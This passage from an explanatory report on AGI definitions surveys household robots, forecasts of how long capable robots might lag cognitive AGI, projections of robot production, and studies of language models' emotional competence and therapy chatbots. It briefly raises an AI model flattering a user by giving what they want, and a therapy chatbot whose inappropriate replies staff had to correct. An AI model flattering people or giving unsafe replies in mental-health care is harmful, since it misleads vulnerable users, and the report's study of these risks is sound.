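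These are separate results, and the coffee test requires both at once. Ai and colleagues don't list using the espresso machine among the tasks that were new to the model, so the model's general training may have included similar machines. Putting a sweet potato in an air fryer was a new task. A person first talked the robot through it step by step, and the team could then use those instructions to train the planning component to do it without help. In Wozniak's test, nobody in the house tells the robot how to use the coffee machine.

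Several other steps remain difficult. Tau's robot had trouble with the front stairs even with a person steering it. Epoch lists unfamiliar appliance controls as unsolved, even for robots that can fold laundry in new homes. Much of the training is also narrower than the test. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours coffee over and over.

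In December, Tau's founder posted a video of a robot making him a burger and then cleaning up. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes the video as one continuous take at four times normal speed. A single take rules out careful editing, but a person could still have been operating the robot.

The other physical tests are further off:

| Test | What it demands | Closest result so far | What is missing |
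|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a strange house | π0.7's espresso, and its work in new kitchens | Doing both together without a coach |
| Marcus's cook | Cook competently in any kitchen | An omelette, shrimp in a pan | Whole recipes, and learning new ones quickly |
| Brooks's test of the hands | Match a six-year-old's dexterity | Lacing a shoe, 83% success | The same skill with other shoes and objects |
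| Nilsson's employment test | Do ordinary jobs, many of them manual | Warehouse picking, towel folding | Whole jobs instead of single tasks |
| Wang and Sun, L4 | Cope with a broad range of new tasks | Loading an air fryer | Many more tasks of that kind |
| Shanghai team's physical AGI | Solve unfamiliar problems in many domains | Three trained chores in new homes, 56% success | Learning new chores cheaply and reliably |

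### Whether the mind or the body fails

A robot that drops a plate may have misjudged where the plate was, gripped it badly or been unable to feel it slipping. The cause matters for forecasts because better AI can correct a misjudgement but can't add a missing sensor.

Remote operation helps to separate these causes. Tau's robots can make beds when a person controls them, so the software is at fault for that chore. The operator presumably knew that a tap should be off, so the claw hands, the camera view or the remote connection more likely caused the dripping taps. Tau attributes the stalling on the first visit to heat shutting down the operator's equipment, a reliability failure.

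Figure's two models ran on identical robots, so bad hands can't explain why one succeeded 9% of the time and the other 56%. The better model's 44% failure rate is harder to interpret, because the robot's body may account for some of it. Having human operators attempt the same trials with the same robots would indicate how much.

Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold a T-shirt using a robot that had never been trained on laundry. The software did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

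Other failures clearly come from the body. Loki's robot can't close a trash bag because it has only one arm. Physical Intelligence's robot, which couldn't feel the force it was using, took about five times as long as a person to turn a key in a lock. Contact and balance are also hard. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin explains that a robot on a stable base can move a block by planning little more than positions, while a humanoid also has to plan forces, speeds and accelerations. He thinks humanoids are rarely the best choice for a job today.

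The hardware is improving. Neo's new hands have touch sensors and can control how hard they grip. But Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot cannot yet work on its own reliably enough to handle everyday chores.

Robots' abilities are also uneven. At a competition in Beijing in August, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, then crashed into the barrier because it couldn't stop. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo and Candelon, 2026) attributes this unevenness to fast progress in the layer that controls balance and slower progress in the layer that turns perception into action.

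Planning a physical task is often easier for a robot than carrying it out. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them keep track of a task, and Epoch expects general language models to do more of this planning. A better language model should therefore help a robot decide where the plates belong, but it may do little to stop the robot from dropping them. Cognitive progress will speed up progress on physical tasks, but by less than it would if planning were the main problem.

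### Two interpretations of the evidence

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, sees robots' limitations as evidence that AI still lacks general intelligence. He has argued for years that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without special training, and a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines that pass professional exams can do neither. Robotaxis now carry passengers, but they needed vastly more driving data than a teenager does. LeCun thinks language models lack a good internal model of how the physical world behaves, and that training on more text won't give them one.

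Much of the evidence supports LeCun. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations in a messier setting, the success rate was only 40%. Figure's robots performed three chores in new homes, but they had learned each chore beforehand. A person operating a robot remotely can often get the same body to do more, which answers the objection to LeCun that robots simply have bad bodies.

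The argument is weaker against definitions of AGI that require only cognitive abilities. The industry also now uses methods close to the remedy LeCun proposes. π0.7 uses a model that generates an image of the result of each step, and Helix 2.5 learned from records of human behaviour instead of text. LeCun prefers models that predict abstract features of a scene to ones that generate images, but if these robots keep improving, that will support his diagnosis and weaken the case for his pessimism about current methods.

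Developers see the same record as an early stage of rapid growth. Yao expects robots to have their "GPT-3.5" moment between 2029 and 2031. Ang explains that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do everyday tasks with a success rate of 80% to 90%. AGIBOT sells more humanoids than any other company and is considering a stock market listing, so Yao has a commercial reason for optimism. Asséo and Candelon expect general help at home to take 10 to 15 years, although Asséo also has business ties to AGIBOT.

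The best evidence for the developers is that more data has produced predictable improvement. Figure trained four models on different amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the model's error in predicting the next movement, and results from the models trained on less data accurately predicted the error of the one trained on the most. Language models improved in a similar way for years. However, the experiment measured prediction error, which can fall steadily without the robot making correspondingly more beds. It also kept model size fixed.

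LeCun and Yao could both be right. Robots might do common chores successfully 85% of the time by 2031 because developers had trained them on each chore, and still fail at unfamiliar ones. Yao's prediction would then be correct, but the robots wouldn't meet the Shanghai team's definition of physical AGI. A better test of their disagreement would be to give a robot a chore that nobody had trained it to do, in a home it had never seen, and count how many demonstrations it needed. If that number fell from thousands to a handful across many chores, LeCun's argument from robotics would be much weaker.

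## How long capable robots might follow cognitive AGI

Estimating the lag between cognitive AGI and capable robots requires forecasters who date both, so a prediction about robots alone, such as Yao's date of 2029 to 2031, isn't enough. The largest group of forecasters who date both is on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public and publishes the median.

### Two Metaculus questions, one with a robot

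Since 2020, Metaculus has run two questions on AGI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and a companion question on the first "general AI system". Only the companion question requires the system to have a body.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a basic Turing test, by text alone | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to catch it out |
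| Language and knowledge | 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to | 90% on average over a large set of exam subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or coding | Beat three-quarters of students at SAT mathematics | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

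In both cases a single unified system must do everything, so a developer can't just combine a chatbot with a separate robot controller. For example, the system should be able to report its progress aloud while it builds the car. The prediction market Manifold reproduces the rules in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

The Ferrari clause is lenient in other ways. One successful demonstration is enough, even after many failures, and the developers may give the system whatever arms and hands suit the job. The question can also resolve without the system building a car, if the developers credibly state that it could build one or if a committee of three decides by majority vote that it qualifies.

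In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, a gap of three years and two months. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. About 1,800 people had answered each question, all of them before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

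The gap was much wider at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, when the medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. The general AI median is now ten years earlier, while the weakly general median has hardly changed.

Both dates have also shifted a lot. The median for general AI was September 2032 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, so it moved almost two years earlier in about four months. In December 2024, the weakly general median was October 2026. It was June 2028 in a copy of Metaculus from June 2026, and September 2027 a few weeks later. The three-year gap between the two medians is not much larger than these shifts.

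### Why the gap is not the robot lag

Besides the model Ferrari, the general AI question requires a harder, two-hour Turing test, broader knowledge and better coding than the other question. When OpenAI's o3 was new, Longterm Wiki judged that AI was furthest behind on robotics and coding. AI has improved enormously at coding since then, so the model Ferrari and the two-hour Turing test are probably most of what remains.

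The weaker system must also play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which general AI doesn't require, so in principle general AI could come first. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against weak AGI because of the game and the demand for a unified system. The game may also explain why the weakly general date hardly moved while language models improved so much. Few laboratories have any reason to teach a leading model a 1984 game under Metaculus's conditions, and if nobody tries, the date slips for reasons unrelated to ability.

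Forecasters may also be responding to a question's label rather than its resolution rules. On another Metaculus question, the median forecast was that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI system. On these figures, a superintelligence would exist before any machine that can hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car. That is barely possible if robots are very far behind, but it's more likely that the 357 people who answered the superintelligence question understood the word "general" differently from the 1,900 who answered the question about a general AI system.

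Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves Metaculus's general AI question will not deserve to be called AGI. A forecaster who agrees but predicts when AGI will arrive, instead of when a system will meet the question's criteria, will give too late a date for the Ferrari model assembly task.

### Forecasts for a household robot

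Metaculus also asks when somebody will develop a reliable and general household robot. In October 2025 the median of 53 forecasters was August 2032, with the middle half of the forecast between April 2029 and June 2038, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). The main question on that page, about a robot that can change a nappy, had a median nine years later. The household robot had almost the same date as general AI, although the robot has to cope with a whole home and the general AI only has to build one model car.

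The same list shows why old forecasts should be read with care. Its forecast for when machines would match a kindergartner at building with Lego was March 2027, but the range began in April 2025, six months before that copy of the list was archived. Some forecasters had evidently not updated their answers.

Traders on Manifold were more optimistic about household robots. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* stood at 49% for a robot before 2030, which implies a median around the start of 2030. Optimism about cheaper and less reliable machines has grown faster. On Metaculus, the probability for *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video cost less than $20,000?* rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026. A robot could meet those conditions by learning tasks from video without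 being able to do them reliably.

### Forecasters who separate the milestones

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and date more specific milestones. The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work better than top experts before 2028.

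Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, all of them had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

Neither milestone involves a robot, so anyone who wants a date for physical AGI has to estimate the additional lag themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, expects a lag. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports his view that an inability to affect the physical world directly will at some point hold back superintelligent AI.

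On 25 November 2026, DeepMind's Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By Minimal AGI he means an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. This definition also has no physical requirement, and he gave no date for an agent that would meet one.

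Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives a date for a physical milestone. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she argues that disputes about whether AGI has arrived are unproductive, and proposes asking when AI could survive and keep growing its own population if every human died. Robots would have to mine quartz, make chips, run power stations and repair one another. This requires far more than one robot doing chores, but less than her last milestone, at which she says humans would be worse than useless in any measurable physical contest.

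In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave these chances of each milestone arriving by the end of the year:

- AI research that runs almost entirely without people: 10%
- AI that beats the top human expert in every field: 5%
- self-sufficient AI: 2.5%

If self-sufficient AI can only come after AI that beats every expert, which is the main route she describes, then in half of the futures where the expert-beating AI appears by December, self-sufficiency follows within months, by the end of the year. This lag applies only to unusually fast futures, in which AI starts improving itself mid-year and then works out how to run industry with roughly 10,000 humanoids or other existing machines. By March, she wrote that she had underestimated AI's capabilities, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026).

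Cotra's longer forecast comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has covered self-driving cars for years. She says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years. He sees less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so they disagree mostly about how long capable robots would take to follow. He imagines an AI that directs human workers through cameras and earpieces, and thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Neither of them gives a more direct estimate of the lag.

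The AI Futures date for cognitive work, around 2027 or 2028, is about eight years earlier than Cotra's forecast of self-sufficiency in ten years. If both forecasts are right, the first capable robot could come much sooner than eight years after cognitive AGI, because self-sufficiency needs mines and chip factories as well as capable robots. The forecasts also come from different people, so the gap between them is not either forecaster's estimate of the lag.

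### Why the lag could be short

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. Remote operators can do more with a robot than its own software can, which supports this view. If Cotra is right, thousands of usable bodies would already exist when cognitive AGI arrived, and new software could be sent to all of them at once.

She also expects physical skills to arrive together. Early AI programs each did a single thing, such as playing chess. Then developers trained models on a broad range of text, and coding, conversation and essay writing improved at about the same time. Training on many physical tasks might do the same for mining, maintenance and construction. Companies are already working on this, so robotics doesn't have to wait for cognitive AGI.

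Once AI can do research, it can look for ways for robots to learn from fewer demonstrations, build better simulators, and test thousands of robot hand designs on a computer before anyone makes one. According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra thinks people disagree about AI largely because they disagree about how much AGI would speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing.

A simple formula shows what is at stake for robots. Suppose the remaining work consists of C years on computers, at today's pace, followed by P years of physical work that AI can't shorten. If AI speeds up the computer work s times, then

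lag = C ÷ s + P

If capable robots are ten years away at today's pace, with seven years of computer work and three of physical work, AI that makes the computer work ten times faster would cut the lag to 3.7 years. If the proportions were reversed, the lag would be 7.3 years. Even infinitely fast AI would only reduce these lags to three and seven years, because the physical work would remain. The lag therefore depends mostly on how much of the work has to happen in the real world, and whether better simulators can reduce that amount.

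Robots may not need hands as good as ours, either. Lee, despite his long timeline, concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesign machines to have bigger knobs. This would shorten the lag for a definition that covers most physical work, but not for one that requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, because the robot would have to use the machines already there.

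### Touch, trials and safety

Rodney Brooks has the most detailed argument for a long lag. He began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands of them to factories. In his 2025 predictions for the decade to 2036, he wrote that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he promised to keep reviewing these five predictions every year until January 2037.

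Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* points out that engineers prepared the data behind machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, even though these systems all seem to learn straight from raw data. Engineers divided sound into frequency bands, using methods from the telephone industry. They arranged pixels in a grid and gave networks a structure modelled on the visual system of animals. Text already comes in words, which programs divide into common pieces. People had spent generations learning how to record, transmit and play back sound, images and language.

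Nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and other nerve endings detect stretching, vibration or an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Video of a person folding a shirt captures none of these sensations, so Brooks thinks companies that train mainly on video are collecting the wrong data.

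He illustrates the point with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. She still lights the match, using her eyes and the sensation left in the rest of her hand. A robot that takes four times as long as a person is already useful for some jobs.

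While moderating the debate between Cotra and Lee, the editor Clara Collier raised another reply, that a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared, just as self-driving cars use radar and laser sensors in place of human eyes. A group at MIT has also built a glove that holds a robot hand next to the wearer's own. The wearer moves both hands together and feels some of the forces, while sensors in the robot's fingers record touch.

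The evidence since Brooks's essay is mixed. He singled out Figure for relying on video, and a year later its robots managed more than half of their chores in unfamiliar homes after training on data about human behaviour. Such data can therefore teach more than his argument might suggest. However, one of the chores was folding towels, and Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that folding needs only a pinch grip and one to three centimetres of precision, and that a camera can check the result. Buttoning a shirt or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, two of the challenges on Holson's list, would test Brooks's claim better.

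If Brooks is right about touch, cognitive AGI would not solve the problem quickly. Even if an AI invented a better sensor in an afternoon, somebody would still have to make it, fit it to many robots and collect data while the robots handle real objects. A simulator can't replace all of that data, because its builders need measurements of real touch to check it against.

Safety slows trials further. Developers can let a thousand copies of a program fail overnight without hurting anyone, but they have to be far more careful with a robot that works around children. A conventional factory robot has a button that cuts its power, but a walking robot may fall on someone if its motors stop. Heavier robots do much more damage when they fall, so manufacturers have built lighter ones, which can't lift much.

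Knowledge that nobody has written down may also delay capable robots. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of technicians know which setting stops which fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is convincing for chips, which are extremely valuable, but less so for the many smaller trades where nobody has much reason to collect the data.

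Most of Brooks's dates are the earliest years in which he thinks something could happen, so they need some adjustment before being compared with a median. For instance, he expects dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes to see them by 2040. He also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

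Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. He bases this on decades in which humans did the research, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over research next year. If they are right, Brooks's estimate is too long for ideas that AI can test on a computer, but it may still hold for hardware such as sensors, gears and artificial skin.

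### From one robot to millions

Under some definitions of AGI, the lag between cognitive AGI and capable robots ends when a laboratory builds one robot that can do any household job. That one robot would change almost nobody's life. Lee estimates that it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots.

He has seen a smaller version of this delay. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, were already bringing people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though as far as he knows they needed no major breakthrough. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, and buyers won't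 accept any of that.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that continued, factories would make around 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Production of four-legged robots, which people buy for inspection and security, doubles every ten months, and production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years.

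They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand becomes almost unlimited. Two things would hold back production:

- Factories: a new one takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months.
- Reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb: a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

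Suppliers can expand, since reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. These estimates assume simple hands. If most manufacturers copied Tesla's hands, with about 50 actuators each, every robot might need three times as many reducers.

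These estimates allow a rough check on Lee's 10 to 20 years. The table shows when the world would make its 100 millionth humanoid, depending on how many it makes in 2031 and how fast production grows after that. The slower growth rate, 38% a year, is how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew over eight years. Brooks considers that rate very high for a complex technology.

| Humanoids made in 2031 | Growth in later years | 100 millionth humanoid |
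|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Doubles every year | 2034 |
| 10 million | 38% a year | 2035 |
| 2 million | Doubles every year | 2036 |
| 2 million | 38% a year | 2040 |

So reaching 100 million robots would take roughly 7 to 13 years from a breakthrough at the end of 2027, a little less than Lee expects. The table does not include robots wearing out, which would lengthen the delay, perhaps by a lot if their elbows fail every week.

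Even 100 million robots might do only a small fraction of the world's physical work, which billions of people do now. At the speeds Epoch AI found, typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, 100 million robots working 20 hours a day would do as much as 25 to 83 million people on eight-hour shifts.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider such robots in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories could build a copy of themselves about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

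Doubling once a year is the faster rate in the table, so robot factories of this kind would bring the date forward by one to four years. They can't speed up production of the first few million robots, which have to be built before they can build anything themselves. The first stage doesn't satisfy a physical requirement, because humans still do the physical work.

Brooks thinks these timelines are far too short. He thinks even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. In 1987 he first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. In 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and they still needed human help when they got stuck.

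He also doubts that robots will get much cheaper. Chips became cheaper because engineers kept shrinking them, but a robot that lifts what a person lifts can't be made much smaller. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that making robots smaller might eventually cut their price by a factor of four. That would bring a robot that costs $50,000 to build, like Tau's, down to $12,500.

Competition can cut prices further than size does. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese firms sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, with the cheapest at about $1,600. Those small machines don't lift patients or furniture, so Brooks may still be right about robots that do, but his factor of four covers only one source of savings.

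### Which definitions need one robot and which need millions

A definition of AGI fixes how much of this delay counts.

| Definition or milestone | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| Metaculus general AI | One system that assembles a model car once |
| Coffee test | One robot that copes with a strange kitchen |
| HLMI and FAOL | Machines that could do the work better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody has built many |
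| The expert panel's AGI, if extended to robots | A robot on sale, within the cost limit |
| Self-sufficient AI | Probably millions of robots, with the mines, factories and power stations to maintain them |
| Machines actually doing most physical work | Hundreds of millions of robots at least |

HLMI and FAOL fall in between because of their cost condition. A laboratory might prove that the technology works by building an excellent robot hand for $100 million, but a robot with that hand would not be cheaper than a cleaner. Prices usually fall as factories make more units, so a definition with a cost limit may require mass production without mentioning it. OpenAI's charter could belong in several rows, because AI might "outperform humans" at a job as soon as one machine does it better, or only once machines are doing the job.

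Metaculus forecasters seem to expect a long period in which AGI exists and people still work. A group of 28 forecast that about 40% of the American population would be employed five years after AGI, compared with around 60% today.

Lee expects companies in that period to use cheap specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying boxes to a robot that can't walk or repairing it when it breaks. In that case, AI could do most physical work fairly early but might take decades more to do the last 1%.

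## Emotional competence in conversation and whether it counts as care

Emotional competence is skill at recognising, understanding and responding well to people's feelings. In conversation it needs no robot, and cognitive-only definitions already include part of it, such as working out what other people believe or want. How much an emotional requirement adds depends on which of four things it demands:

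- recognising what a person feels
- choosing a reply that helps
- sustaining a relationship over months or years
- feeling concern for the person

A good friend does all four, so people rarely have to tell them apart. But even a human can do the first three without the fourth, as a skilled con artist does.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five multiple-choice tests that psychologists use on adults. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting, and the test-taker picks one of five ways to respond. The correct answers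 come from experts or psychological theory. Each model took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025.

| What the test-taker must do | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Identify a blend of two emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Choose the best action for someone in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| Manage one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
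| Respond to another person's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

Some of these items are online, so they may have been in the models' training data. Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the models' scores, because ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests. The 467 people who took both the original and new versions found them about equally hard on average, and a separate group of raters thought only 12% of the new scenarios closely resembled an old one. The human scores came mostly from students and paid online volunteers, so the models beat ordinary test-takers but not necessarily nurses or counsellors.

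The last test in the table is also relevant to flattery. Giving the other person what they want is the right answer in only four of its 20 items, so a model that always did so would score 20%. The models averaged 75%, which means they can usually tell when pleasing someone is a mistake, though they might still make that mistake in a real conversation.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion recognition and conversation separately, using 480 items in English and Chinese. Of the nine models, all from 2025, GPT-5 was second best at recognising and reasoning about emotions in both languages. In conversation, it came last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2 came first in English conversation but sixth on the recognition and reasoning tasks.

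In one conversation, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao identified this contrast as what hurt her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and moved on to communication techniques and a list of options. Yet in English, GPT-5 ranked second at helping users manage their emotions and last at sounding natural. A stiff reply can apparently still be useful, so even "choosing a reply that helps" covers two skills that don't always go together.

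The models were weakest on feelings that a speaker conceals. None got more than 38% of these right in English. For example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior felt hurt, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. Newer models may do better, but the weakness matters for care because many patients say they are fine when they aren't.

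### Ratings of empathy, with and without a label

Multiple-choice tests don't measure how a reply feels to the person who gets it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an early comparison that used medical questions from an online forum. Medical professionals read a doctor's answer and an AI's answer to each question without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and thought the AI's answers were more empathetic.

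*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) included trained crisis responders in its comparison with AI. This is a harder test for AI than a comparison with doctors who answer strangers on a forum, who may not take much time over their tone. The 556 participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew who had written each one.

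Other experiments found that who people think wrote a message does matter. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues showed people AI-generated messages and varied only the supposed author. According to Hebrew University, more than 6,000 participants across nine studies rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that a human author had used AI. The effect came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care.

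A replication in February 2026 found much less of this. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to rate advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. GPT-4 had written half of it and humans the other half, and the labels were independent of the true author. These are the average ratings of quality, out of five:

| True author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
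|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The AI label lowered ratings slightly, but the drop did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4's advice labeled as AI scored higher than human advice labeled as human. GPT-4's advice had no advantage when participants rated whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions.

The two sets of results may differ because of who did the rating. Rubin's participants described an emotional experience of their own and waited for an answer, while Festor's and Ovsyannikova's judged replies meant for somebody else. Whether a reply comes from a human probably matters more to someone who wants comfort than to someone assessing the writing.

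In four studies, Wenger and colleagues let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond, always knowing which they would get. Participants picked the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The result was the same in the fourth study, where 148 people described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. On a seven-point scale, it was about 0.9 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote them, but only 0.2 when the writers were crisis responders and others chosen for their empathy. No study compared AI with a participant's own friend or sister, who would know the history behind the problem. Participants also rated the AI only after choosing it, which may have made their ratings more favourable.

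### Therapy chatbots

People can give high ratings to replies that don't help them. A man who complains about his wife may feel better understood by a reply that takes his side than by one that asks what she thinks, but taking his side may harm his marriage. Clinical trials avoid part of this problem by measuring symptoms.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, then randomly gave about half of them access and put the rest on a waiting list. After eight weeks, Therabot's users had an average reduction of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about weight and body image, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental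 Health Benefits* (2025). Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist.

Those percentages measure how much users changed from the start of the study. The advantage over the waiting group was presumably smaller, since some people recover without treatment. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies from Therabot. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

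An ordinary chatbot may help people about as well as one built for therapy. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, plain ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no chatbot. Neither clearly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The trial found no clear difference between the two chatbots, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest one.

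*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. The average chatbot user ended up less depressed than roughly 66% of the comparison group (an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations), but anxiety hardly changed.

Eight of the ten chatbots in that analysis picked their replies from a prepared set, so we can learn little from the result about current language models, but it is more useful for the argument about care. If a program with stock replies can relieve depression, as a good self-help book can, relief doesn't prove that the program understood anyone, let alone that it was concerned about them.

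### Loneliness, dependence and long-term use

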